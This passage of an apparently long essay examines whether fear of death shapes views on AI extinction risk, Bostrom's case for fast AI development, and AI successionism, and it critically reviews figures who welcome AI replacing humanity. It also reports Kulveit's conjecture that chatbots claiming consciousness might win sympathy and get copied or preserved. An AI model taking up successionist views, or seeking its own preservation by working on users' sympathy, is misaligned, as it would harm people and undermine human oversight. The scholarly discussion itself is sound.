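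Researchers could test the two accounts by comparing how people with different levels of fear of death respond to the infertile world. Comparing people by religious belief would be less useful, because both accounts allow that those who expect to go to heaven may have less need for humanity to last. Researchers could first measure fear of death with questionnaires and word-fragment tasks, and later ask participants to imagine that no more children will be born and rate how worthwhile various activities would seem. If Scheffler is right, cancer research should lose much of its value and relief from pain almost none, and people who hardly fear death should give much the same ratings as people who fear it intensely. If concern for humanity is mainly a defence, the ratings should fall far more among people who fear death intensely, and reducing their fear beforehand should make the fall smaller.

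## What people do when the collective itself could end

Scheffler imagined a last generation, but nuclear weapons gave people a real reason to ask whether anyone would come after them. If a person's comfort about dying depends on humanity continuing, evidence that humanity might end should weaken that comfort and bring back the fear of death. Lifton worked out this consequence for nuclear war decades before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence.

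### Nuclear weapons and the modes of immortality

A nuclear war could destroy what most of Lifton's five modes rely on. Someone who hopes to live on through grandchildren needs them to be born, and a novelist needs readers. Even nature, which had once seemed limitless, was vulnerable to nuclear weapons. In Partisan Review, Lifton counted the theological mode as threatened too, although a bomb could not destroy heaven. He also thought rapid historical change had already weakened the religious images that supported this mode. That left only the mystic's experience, and Lifton suspected that drugs and other "turned-on" states had become popular because people were losing confidence in the other four modes.

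Lifton returned to the subject in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (1987). He observed that people regularly imagine the world going on without them, which is why they buy life insurance and make wills, but find it much harder to imagine a world with no people in it. He thought that people can use language and imagination, which developed to help them live, to picture an interruption in human events, but have no experience from which to picture those events ending.

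### Numbing and nuclearism

Survivors of Hiroshima told Lifton that within minutes of the explosion they stopped feeling anything, though they could see what was happening around them. He called this psychic numbing, and came to believe that people living under the threat of nuclear war had a milder form of it. They knew about the weapons but went on with their lives as if they didn't. A numbed person may acknowledge the danger in a survey and still feel nothing about it.

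Fear is only one possible cause of this calm. If Lifton was right that people can't picture an empty world, they might feel little about extinction because they have nothing definite to react to. Officials also had an interest in keeping people calm. Lifton describes a panel that advised the US government in 1956 on whether Americans would support policies that risked nuclear war. The panel wanted public discussions to include fewer "symbols and images of disaster" because it feared that stressing annihilation would weaken support for those policies. The government did little to carry out the plan, but it shows that public calm may be partly the result of other people's efforts.

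The second reaction, "nuclearism", is to embrace the weapon itself. In 1970 Lifton saw it as the worst form of a wider tendency to treat technology as a new mode of immortality, with the space programme as a more attractive form. His newspaper essay, *The Age of ‘Trickle-Down Nuclearism’ Is Almost Upon Us* (1999), attributes nuclearism to military planners on both sides of the Cold War. He wrote that the weapons seemed godlike to them in their power both to destroy the world and to prevent its destruction. He found an extreme case in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leader wanted to start a world war that only he and his disciples would survive.

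Most nuclear planners were unlike him. A planner could rely on nuclear weapons because he believed, perhaps correctly, that they deterred an attack. Lifton gave this possibility little weight. When a group at Harvard argued in the 1980s that the world would have to live with nuclear weapons and manage the risk, he called their book intellectually and morally scandalous and treated it as another attempt to make the abnormal seem normal. Lifton's account rests on interviews and interpretation, and it offers no way to tell a frightened planner from one who had weighed the alternatives.

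Lifton also described a more hopeful reaction. People who recognise that they share one fate may develop what he called a "species self", a sense of being bound to all human beings. In his account, the threat could make people go numb, worship the weapon or identify with humanity.

### Fear for a group's future

The psychologists Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe developed a way to measure "collective angst", the concern that one's group may not exist or flourish in the future. It differs from fear of a present danger, since a speaker of a dying language may be safe and still feel angst about the language's future.

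In four studies, Wohl, Branscombe and a colleague examined what this feeling leads people to do. Participants felt more angst after reading about a threat to their group's existence, whether the threat was to its members' lives or to its culture. French Canadians who felt more angst about the threat from English Canada wanted more strongly to do things that would strengthen their own group. Jewish participants also wanted this more strongly if they thought about the Holocaust more often, or if the researchers had just reminded them of it.

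These results fit the idea that people protect a group through which they hope to live on, but participants could have responded the same way without that hope. A French Canadian, for example, may want her language to survive because she loves it. *How Is Existential Threat Related to Intergroup Conflict?* also criticises the measure. Some versions contain questions about threats to a way of life, while others include statements such as "I feel confident that Israel will survive". The difference matters a great deal for AI because people who expect human extinction, unlike those who expect English to replace French, do not expect to have living descendants.

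Angst also doesn't lead reliably to one kind of behaviour. According to *Our ways will not change*, research has linked it to hostile attitudes toward outsiders, yet *Extinction Threat and Reciprocal Threat Reduction* links it to willingness to compromise in long-running conflicts. Threatened people may also leave their group. Hirschberger points out that a collective trauma often binds people more closely to their group, but can also make them doubt whether it is wise to belong to one whose members are in danger. A person can emigrate from a threatened country and raise her children in another language, but she can't leave the human species, so if she wants to stop depending on its future, she has to stop caring about it or place her hopes elsewhere, perhaps in the machines themselves.

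### How bad people think extinction would be

If people count on humanity to outlast them, they should regard extinction as far worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people do, with about 2,500 participants from the British and American public and among British students.

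Researchers adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 per cent and everyone. Parfit had thought the second difference far greater, because only extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Fewer than a quarter of the British participants agreed. Most thought extinction ought to be prevented, but they didn't regard it as uniquely bad.

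Some changes to the question made a large difference. When the victims were zebras, nearly half the participants judged that losing the last of them was the greater loss. The share was about the same when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone, which is close to Scheffler's infertility case. Participants were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long term, and a clear majority did so when told that survival would lead to a future far better than the present. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people considering a human catastrophe think mainly of the immediate deaths and suffering.

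The zebra result is hard to explain if concern about extinction comes from the fear of death. People don't hope to live on through zebras, yet participants were more likely to see special value in the survival of zebras than in the survival of humans. A defender could reply that judgements about hypothetical cases show what people believe on reflection, while the defence works outside awareness, or that only some people depend on humanity in this way. The researchers found that people already committed to reducing existential risk usually judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. This fits the second reply, but most of those people had read the arguments about future generations, which is enough to explain their answers.

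### Disbelief, alarm and haste

Terror management theory can also be applied to AI. Suppose a woman takes comfort from the thought that humanity will continue, and then reads that advanced AI might end it. The warning threatens a belief that protects her from the fear of death, so the theory predicts that she will defend herself.

She could reject the warning. If AI isn't dangerous, humanity will still outlast her. The closest evidence is in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, in which Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues ran five studies on how people respond to predictions of humanity's end. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article making such a prediction than people without that belief. Lifshin told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that believers in literal immortality should find the information less threatening because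 they expect to live on anyway. In the other three studies, thinking about symbolic immortality made the believers more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end.

We would expect this if people reject such news to protect a hope that depends on humanity. But the first two studies have another possible explanation, which is that many religions teach that the world will end, and believers more easily accept an article that agrees with their religion. The last three are harder to explain this way because they compared believers with other believers. But these three studies were about the end of the world in general, and they come from the same literature whose findings have often failed to replicate.

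Alternatively, the woman could believe the warning and try to protect humanity by giving money, supporting regulation or changing her career. Research on collective angst would suggest this response. Her fear of death would then make her more worried about AI and more active, whereas it would make her less so if she disbelieved the warning.

People who hope that AI will cure ageing are counting instead on literal immortality, so a long pause in AI research threatens them more directly than a risk to future generations does. They would probably want the research to go faster, and become more impatient when they think about their own deaths.

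| Reaction | What the person is counting on | What a reminder of death should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Humanity's future | Lower belief in the risk |
| Alarm | Humanity's future | Raise belief in the risk and support for precautions |
| Haste | His own life, extended by AI | Raise support for faster development, whatever he believes about the risk |

### The reasoned case for haste

A person can want AI to arrive quickly without being driven by fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die within about a century if nothing changes. A superintelligent AI might kill them sooner, but it might also develop medicine that stops ageing.

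His simplest version compares life expectancies. Let *p* be the probability that AI kills everyone, *l* the average number of years people have left without it, and *L* the number they would have if it went well. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *l*

Bostrom takes *l* to be 40 years. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy twenty-year-old, *L* would be about 1,400 years. The gamble is then worth taking unless *p* is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

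That figure depends heavily on *L*. If AI only doubled the years people have left, the limit would be 50 per cent. The inequality also compares building AI with never building it, so it doesn't show how fast to build it. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of those alive, and a year's delay would deprive them of their chance of a longer life. By a rough calculation that ignores age and gives distant years full weight, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 19.4 per cent or lower. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research and for people who care less about distant years. In many of these models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

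Bostrom's calculation deliberately gives no weight to later generations, so in an extinction each person loses only the 40 years she would otherwise have had. Someone who hopes to live on through humanity would lose that too, so she should accept much less risk than he calculates. Ident
ification with humanity and the wish for a longer life therefore favour opposite choices about timing, even if the fear of death lies behind both.

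*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter critical of Bostrom's earlier work, argues that he treats mortality as one of the problems that a posthuman existence should solve. This may be a fair description of his aims, but a wish to live longer is not evidence of terror. Comparing age groups could help distinguish the two. If the haste is reasoned, a woman of eighty should be in much more of a hurry than her granddaughter, who can wait thirty years for a safer system. If the haste comes from fear, it should be strongest among those who fear death most, and in the Chinese survey by Xiao and colleagues older people feared it less.

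### Whether the theory has a rule

Disbelief and alarm are opposite reactions, so researchers can test the theory only if, before the experiment, they state a rule for predicting who will react in which way.

People's hopes should partly predict how they respond when humanity itself could end. Those who expect AI to extend their own lives should want it developed quickly, while those who care more about humanity's future should react with disbelief or alarm. Researchers could measure both hopes beforehand. It is harder to predict who will react with disbelief and who with alarm, because both reactions come from the same attachment to humanity.

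How people respond to a threat to the collective may depend on whether they think it can be averted. In 2008 the psychologists Jamie Goldenberg and Jamie Arndt proposed that people who are consciously thinking about death are more likely to look after their health if they believe that doing so will work, and more likely to push death out of mind if they don't. If the same is true of the risk from AI, people who think it is manageable will try to reduce it, while those who feel helpless will stop believing in it or stop thinking about it.

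Research on collective angst doesn't fit this rule neatly. *Will We Be Harmed, Will It Be Severe, Can We Protect Ourselves?* reports that people in Quebec felt angst when they judged a threat to their group to be likely and severe and thought the group unable to protect itself. A sense of helplessness therefore went with more concern, whereas the health model predicts that it makes people turn away. In the earlier studies, concern also went with a wish to strengthen the group. These findings might be compatible with the model if helpless people worry at first and later stop thinking about the danger, or if they wish to strengthen the group without acting. But nobody has shown which happens, and a rule that allows for both concern and turning away can't predict how people will respond.

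Beliefs about who controls the outcome may also matter. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes research led by Matthew Billet on people in North America who expect the world to end. He and his colleagues asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. According to UC Irvine, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action to prevent it. Those who thought God was in control were less likely to support preventive measures.

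The rule based on control predicts these reactions correctly, but so does common sense. People have good reason to act against a danger that humans are causing and can stop, but little reason to pass laws against one they believe God wills. To support terror management theory, researchers would have to show that the fear of death also affects these reactions. If it does, a reminder of death should strengthen whichever reaction the rule predicts, and boosting another buffer against that fear, such as self-esteem, should weaken it.

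### What surveys about AI have found

Studies of attitudes to AI offer some support for each of the three predictions, but hardly any measured the fear of death.

The closest thing to a measure of disbelief is "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI that neglects its dangers. The name comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who accused fellow technologists of avoiding dark conclusions. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 543 people from several countries. Those who felt in control of their own lives had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion partly accounted for the link. To the researchers' surprise, risk aversion was largely unrelated to pessimism aversion.

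Pessimism aversion overlapped strongly with single questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively, so it may measure little beyond a liking for AI. The name also implies that optimists are avoiding something, when some of them may have found the evidence reassuring. People who felt in control of their lives were keener on AI, which is not what one might expect from Rutjens's experiments, where people who had recalled a lack of control had more faith in technological progress. A lasting trait can work differently from a passing mood, but the result counts against the idea that people embraced AI mainly because they felt helpless.

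In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Seven statements measured fear of it, including "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality". On a five-point scale, fear averaged 3.38 and positive feelings 2.61. Even so, the same people were mildly favourable to AI itself, averaging 4.79 out of 7.

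People who feared the singularity more had less favourable attitudes to AI (a correlation of −0.30), but in the researchers' full statistical model the total effect of fear on attitudes was positive, at 0.317. The sign probably changed because the model also included positive feelings about the singularity, which were strongly and negatively correlated with fear (−0.58). This can happen when a model uses two closely related measures to explain the same attitudes. The model compares people who differ in fear but have equally warm feelings about the singularity, and few real people differ in that way. The positive effect is therefore probably not a sign that frightened people are drawn to AI.

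Participants with programming skills expected slightly fewer bad consequences. They might identify with technology more than others do, but they also know more about it. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it had no questions about death.

*The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety* (Ermut, 2024), a master's thesis at Başkent University in Ankara, comes closer. Ermut gave adults recruited through social media questionnaires on attitudes to AI, anxiety about AI and existential concerns, including death and a lack of meaning. She expected people with positive attitudes to AI to have fewer existential concerns, but found no significant relationship between the two.

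A null result of this kind is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. If fear of death made some people dismiss the danger and others dwell on it, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation. Researchers can check for this without another experiment, because opinions should then vary more among people who fear death intensely than among people who hardly fear it. If they vary equally in both groups, cancelling is an unlikely explanation. The result is also weak evidence because Ermut's questionnaire was about AI in general, and a person can dislike chatbots without expecting them to end humanity.

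*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 Americans about AI, including their fears of catastrophe. Half had just spent at least ten minutes using a chatbot. Most respondents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People with higher self-esteem were more positive about AI, and lonely or neurotic people were less positive. The survey dates from June 2023, before most people had used AI much, so it is weak evidence of what Americans think now.

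Terror management theorists could explain the finding on self-esteem by saying that strong self-esteem protects people well from anxiety, leaving them no need to worry. But the theorists might equally have predicted that such people, having less to defend, would look at the danger more calmly and admit it more readily. The simplest explanation is that contented people tend to expect good things.

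Experiments on warnings provide better evidence about disbelief. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. Headlines about existential threats made people more afraid of them, but participants were still much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs.

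The warnings raised concern, at least on average and in the short term. This suggests that people don't mainly defend themselves by disbelief, since the warnings would then have had little effect or even backfired. People worried more about present harms, which looks like the pattern Schubert and colleagues found, in which people attend to immediate suffering and give little thought to the long term. It could also be a defence, because worrying about jobs is less disturbing than worrying about extinction. But present harms are more certain, and that alone could explain the difference.

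### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured people's belief in extinction from AI after a reminder of death. The nearest studies each cover only part of this question. Lifshin and colleagues studied belief in humanity's end, but not in connection with AI. *How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* reports a survey and four experiments on how the threat from AI affects people's trust in advertising by hotels and travel companies, not their belief in extinction.

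The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would first ask participants how much they count on humanity's future, how much they hope AI will extend their own lives, and whether they think the risk of extinction from AI can be reduced. Some weeks later, half would write about death and half about dental pain. Everyone would then estimate the probability of extinction from AI and say how fast AI should be developed. These last two questions have to be separate because someone who hopes AI will save their life may think it quite likely to kill them and still want fast development.

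The sample would have to be much larger than those in Padua and Valencia. Suppose the reminder lowers belief in the risk by 0.37 standard deviations among people who feel helpless and has no effect on the rest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 235 people in each of the four groups, or 940 in all. If the reminder also raised belief by the same amount among the rest, about 60 people in each group would be enough.

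## Accepting AI as humanity's heir

Someone who takes comfort in humanity's future and then comes to believe that AI will end humanity could keep that comfort by counting the machines as humanity's continuation. Extinction would then seem more like one generation making way for the next. AI successionism is the view that it would be good, noble or inevitable for AI to replace humanity. If fear of death draws people to whatever will outlast them, some should find this view attractive.

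In September 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. In her Vox essay *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she writes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, and denies that successionism is a fringe view. An event of this kind can show that the view has influential followers, but not that it has many. Samuel thinks the average person would find it repugnant.

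### Whether succession is inevitable, good or a way of living on

Successionists often combine three independent claims: that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does, that this would be good, and that human beings would live on in the AI. Only the third offers symbolic immortality.

The argument for inevitability is mainly that if one company or country stops developing AI, another will continue, so nobody can prevent the outcome by stopping. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who opposes successionism, collected many of its supporters' statements in his October 2025 post *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that people can only choose whether to hasten the technological revolution themselves or wait for others to start it. Such a revolution might leave humanity alive, so showing that it is inevitable wouldn't show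 that AI will replace humanity. A person can also believe that replacement is coming and still dread it.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism in 2022, presents the rise of AI as both inevitable and desirable. He argues from thermodynamics that futures in which matter captures and uses up more energy are more likely, and that people should help bring them about by developing AI as fast as possible. The movement, he has written, "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if he is right about the physics, a tendency in nature is no reason to assist it. Living bodies tend to decay, for example, and doctors try to prevent it.

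Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, makes a better moral argument. He told the audience that consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it like a torch, he said, but may not be the best carrier. If AI could carry it much further and experience bliss that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He thought it would be silly to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

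This argument has some force for anyone who thinks that conscious life matters wherever it occurs. But many possible AIs would not qualify as heirs, since a machine that killed everyone and felt nothing would not carry conscious life on. Faggella therefore has his own reasons to fear an AI disaster. His argument is a reason to create conscious machines, but they could exist alongside human beings. It needs an extra premise, perhaps that human beings would be in the way, before it becomes a reason to let humanity die.

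Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The word compares a preference for one's own species to racism. If a digital mind could think and feel as a person does, being made of different material would be a poor reason to ignore its interests. But people who reject racism want different groups to live together as equals, so the comparison supports at most equal treatment for AI. Musk's own position has become less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. As the philosopher Émile Torres notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers thought Musk was endorsing the replacement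 of humanity, although he didn't say what should happen to people afterwards.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made the claim about living on most directly. He called future machines "mind children", the title of his 1988 book, and described them as "ourselves in more potent form". He gave this as his reason for being less alarmed than many people. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, also compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton asked an interviewer whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*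 identifies the interviewer as David A. Price, who coined the name "cheerful apocalyptics" for people with such views.

Sutton's comparison is mostly about control. Parents do try to raise children who won't need controlling, but they can rely on a child having roughly human feelings, and hardly any parent would be at peace with being killed by their child. Moravec's comparison is about survival, and so is a remark that a researcher from a major AI company made to Samuel over drinks after the symposium. The researcher said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

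People can also look forward to a future without humans while denying that anything of us would survive in it. The British philosopher Nick Land expects capitalism to produce a superintelligence and bring the human species to an end. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who says this line of thought makes people face the fact that they will die and that "none of our beliefs, values and ideals will ever truly survive". The hope of living on is therefore unlikely to explain Land's appeal to his readers.

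### Kulveit's explanation of why the idea could spread

Kulveit sets aside the question of whether successionism is true and asks why people might pass it on. His argument runs as follows.

1. AI progress and its risks are painful to think about. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet want to see themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and the prospect of a future with nothing valuable in it is dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.
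2. These beliefs and wishes conflict, and people feel the conflict as discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Kulveit draws on a theory that treats the brain as a machine for making predictions, which tries to reduce errors and contradictions in its picture of the world.
3. An idea that removes the discomfort therefore has an advantage in spreading, whether or not it is true.
4. People constantly recombine ideas that already exist. The available materials include disgust at human cruelty, guilt about animals and the environment, the struggle against racism, the image of AIs as children, and the belief that history has a direction.
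5. Some combinations will make the replacement of humanity seem noble or inevitable. Those who believe them can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and expect the future to be good, so these combinations will spread.

The first step is plausible. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) describes something very complex happening inside AI systems that nobody can fully explain or predict, and calls this "inherently very scary". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is the sort of person Kulveit has in mind. But he expressed his fear in public and kept building AI, which suggests that a builder can live with the tension without accepting humanity's replacement.

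The later steps are harder to test. Kulveit acknowledges that people can relieve the same tension by thinking that the risk is low, that it is better for "the good guys" to build AI first, or that they have to stay close to the work to make it safe. He calls successionism a less common outcome. Its remaining rare would not refute his account, because people could have relieved the tension in one of the other ways. He does make one falsifiable prediction, that the pressure should increase as very capable AI gets closer and be stronger among people who are socially close to those developing it.

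A survey might well find more successionists inside AI companies than outside them, but this would only weakly support Kulveit's account. People who already admire machine intelligence are more likely to apply for such jobs, and employees hear more of the arguments for succession. A better test would be to survey the same people before they join a company and again two years later, and to ask how troubled they feel about their work. On Kulveit's account, those who were most troubled at first should be the most likely to adopt a comforting story, and should feel better afterwards.

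Kulveit adds that AI systems might spread these ideas themselves. A chatbot that claims to be conscious may get more sympathy and help from its users, which may lead more people to copy or preserve it. Companies that sell chatbots have the opposite incentive, because they want their products to seem harmless. Kulveit does not claim to know which influence is stronger.

One reader objected in the comments that Kulveit relied too heavily on relief from tension as an explanation, and argued that reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-term future plays a substantial part in why most people hold their views. A similar story could explain belief in extinction from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of that belief's appeal is the feeling of having a secret and important insight, but few people would accept this as the main reason careful thinkers hold it.

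Kulveit replied that he was not claiming most ideas spread by relieving tension. The rule to stop at red lights spreads because it is useful, and many religions spread partly because their followers are taught to convert others. He thought successionism needed a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events, control the physical world or cooperate. In his view, almost no philosophers endorse the versions he discussed, and questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find impressive arguments for nearly any answer. He agreed that belief in AI risk was also a somewhat strange case.

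The reply answers part of the objection, but at a cost. Kulveit had promised to explain the spread of successionism without judging its truth, and now his explanation depends partly on the arguments for it being bad. If Faggella's argument is better than Kulveit thinks, some people may believe it simply because it persuaded them. (Whether a comforting motive would discredit their belief is a separate question.)

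### Distress about AI and the fear of one's own death

Kulveit's explanation differs from terror management theory, though the two are easy to confuse because both describe a belief that relieves distress. None of his five sources of tension is the fear of one's own death. He comes closest to it when he encourages readers to consider whether part of their tension about AI comes from an underlying anxiety, which he doesn't identify.

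The two explanations therefore apply to different people. A twenty-five-year-old engineer may rarely think about dying and still feel guilty about the AI she is building. Kulveit would expect her to be tempted by successionism, but less so if she left to work in a hospital. A retired teacher with a fatal illness and no connection to AI has no such guilt. If he hopes to live on through humanity but now doubts that it will last, terror management theory might predict that he would welcome AI as an heir.

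Another reader of Kulveit's post compared how people cope with death and with the prospect of an AI takeover. In both cases, some decide that fighting the inevitable is pointless, some avoid the subject, and some come to see the event as natural or meaningful. The reader thought successionism belonged in the last group. The comparison is reasonable, but people may handle two frightening subjects in the same way without fear of one causing their response to the other.

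Fear of death might even turn people against successionism. If AI replaced humanity within a few years, the successionist would die along with everyone else. A person who mainly fears annihilation might accept this, just as Castano and colleagues suggested that a soldier might accept dying for a lasting nation. Mind uploading or medicine that stops ageing is a better option for someone who wants to go on living.

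Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has expressed that wish. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes his 2017 blog post, in which he wrote that humanity could either fade away after starting digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it, and favoured merging. He has also said that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and signed up with a company that hopes to do this for its customers. Such a person hopes for literal immortality, so he needs AI to preserve him and not merely to inherit the world.

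Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, uses this difference to argue that the term "AI successionism" hides a wider danger. Torres thinks many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our species, but want those posthumans to be transformed humans rather than a separate creation. Torres expects these posthumans to have no reason to keep ordinary people around, so humanity would disappear in either case. Many people who want to enhance themselves would reject that prediction. The distinction is still useful for the theory of symbolic immortality, because a transformed human lineage has a much clearer claim to continue humanity than a newly built machine does.

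### Whether the heir would continue us

Perceived collective continuity has two parts, a lasting culture and a connected history. An AI heir might well have the connected history, since humans would have built it and an accurate history of its origins would have to include them. Torres describes such an heir as an invasive species released on an island, with no evolutionary relation to the people it displaced. But nations can seem continuous to their members despite conquest and large-scale immigration, so perceived continuity may not require biological descent.

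Cultural continuity is more doubtful. Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which reassured the researcher whom Samuel met. But an heir could learn from a culture without keeping it, as a conqueror might learn a language to give orders and stop using it once nobody was left to obey. The heirs that successionists find most attractive may also be the least like us. Faggella hopes for forms of moral value that humans could never dream of, and the more these differ from human values, the less of our culture the heir would preserve.

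On Parfit's account of what remains after death, a novelist whose books helped to train an AI might leave many connections in it, but a farmer who never wrote anything down would leave almost none, however much he approved of being replaced. So even if some people lived on in an AI, humanity as a whole would not live on in the same way.

Most successionist arguments don't require the heir to continue anything. To tell approval from identification, one could ask a successionist about an AI built by aliens, with experiences as good as those he hopes for but no connection with Earth. If he would be equally happy for it to replace humanity, he approves of valuable minds and isn't trying to live on through them. Faggella's argument about the torch seems to apply equally to the alien AI. So does Page's complaint about speciesism, since a person can object to cruelty to whales without identifying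 with them.

Moravec would presumably care about the difference, because he described the machines as our offspring and as ourselves. It is less clear whether Verdon would. According to Samuel, he calls his movement a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. He seems to identify with a process that may not depend on who continues it, so an alien AI could satisfy him too. A few published phrases are weak evidence for any of these judgements, and someone who gives a moral argument in public might take a more personal comfort in private.

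Even a successionist who identifies with AI may do so for reasons unrelated to the fear of death. Nobody appears to have published measurements of successionists' death anxiety, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about death found mind uploading more acceptable, but uploading is meant to save the person. In Rutjens's study of Dutch adults, a reminder of death had no detectable effect on how much technological progress they expected.

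Some writers infer a fear of death from the stories technologists tell about AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares predictions about AI with religious prophecies in which a corrupt world passes through disaster to paradise, and interprets the warnings as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. The dream Thelot describes does involve death, since it includes extending the body's life and freeing the mind from the body. But this is again a hope for literal immortality, and most of the essay is about people who fear superintelligence, not people who would welcome being replaced by it. The similarity between the predictions and the prophecies also doesn't show that they have the same cause.

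An experiment could test more directly whether accepting AI as an heir is a defence against the fear of death. Participants would write about either death or dental pain and, after a delay, read about an AI that peacefully replaces humanity several centuries from now. In one version the AI would preserve human languages, art and history, and in the other it would discard them but have equally happy experiences. If people want an heir through which to live on, the death reminder should raise approval mainly for the AI that preserves human culture. If it raised approval equally for both, or for neither, cultural continuity would not explain why the idea is comforting. The experiment would also need to measure death-thought accessibility after participants read about the AI, to see whether the prospect of an heir had calmed them.

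### The humanist reply

Samuel replies to the successionists that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view, because value is "always value to someone". In her view, human beings are valuable to human beings and don't have to justify their existence by being the best available carriers of consciousness. She recalls a Jewish teaching that each person should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She writes that in her years of reporting on AI, she has watched more and more people forget the second.

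This is a good reply to anyone who claims that a neutral judge would favour the machines. It is less effective against Faggella's claim that the machines' lives would be good, because conscious AIs would presumably be valuable to themselves. A successionist could ask why our preference for ourselves should count for more than theirs. Samuel could answer that these AIs don't yet exist, so nobody wrongs them by declining to create them, whereas the people they would replace are already alive.

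In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means*, Bakewell objects to the wish to transform humanity and the wish to retire it. She says both treat our present humanity as "something transitional or wrong", to be left behind instead of dealt with as it is. Samuel thinks a humanism that only defends people as they are now is too weak, because there is no fixed human nature to preserve. Farming changed the shape of human jaws long before anyone thought of editing genes. For the same reason, she finds it insufficient to say that technology should cure disease but not enhance the species, which is how she reads Pope Leo's recent encyclical. The philosopher Shannon Vallor likewise calls the older view "the naive version of humanism".

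Kulveit's arguments against successionism don't depend on keeping humanity as it is. He allows that some later generation might choose to hand over to AI, but thinks people are still far from being as wise as they could become, individually or together, and should improve before deciding. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day, then relying on the much bolder claim that whatever form is likely to happen soon would be good. Since most people want their own children to inherit the future, he expects that anyone replacing humanity with AI would have to use force or deception.

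A successionist like Faggella can't easily dismiss the argument for waiting, because extinction is irreversible and he cares what the successor is like. A delay of a few centuries would matter very little on the time scale he appeals to. He could say that competition makes waiting impossible, but then he would rely on the claim that succession is inevitable, and he would have no reason to welcome whichever successor happened to win.

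Humanists who accept that humanity will change still have to decide how much it can change and remain humanity. Samuel doesn't expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years, and someone who hopes to live on through descendants that remote already hopes to live on through beings she might not recognise. Scheffler thought it mattered that human beings survive, even if later generations change in ways we would not welcome. Someone who agrees with him can prefer those descendants to a machine because they will come from many generations of parents who raised their children and had some say in what they became.

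## What a hidden motive shows about a belief

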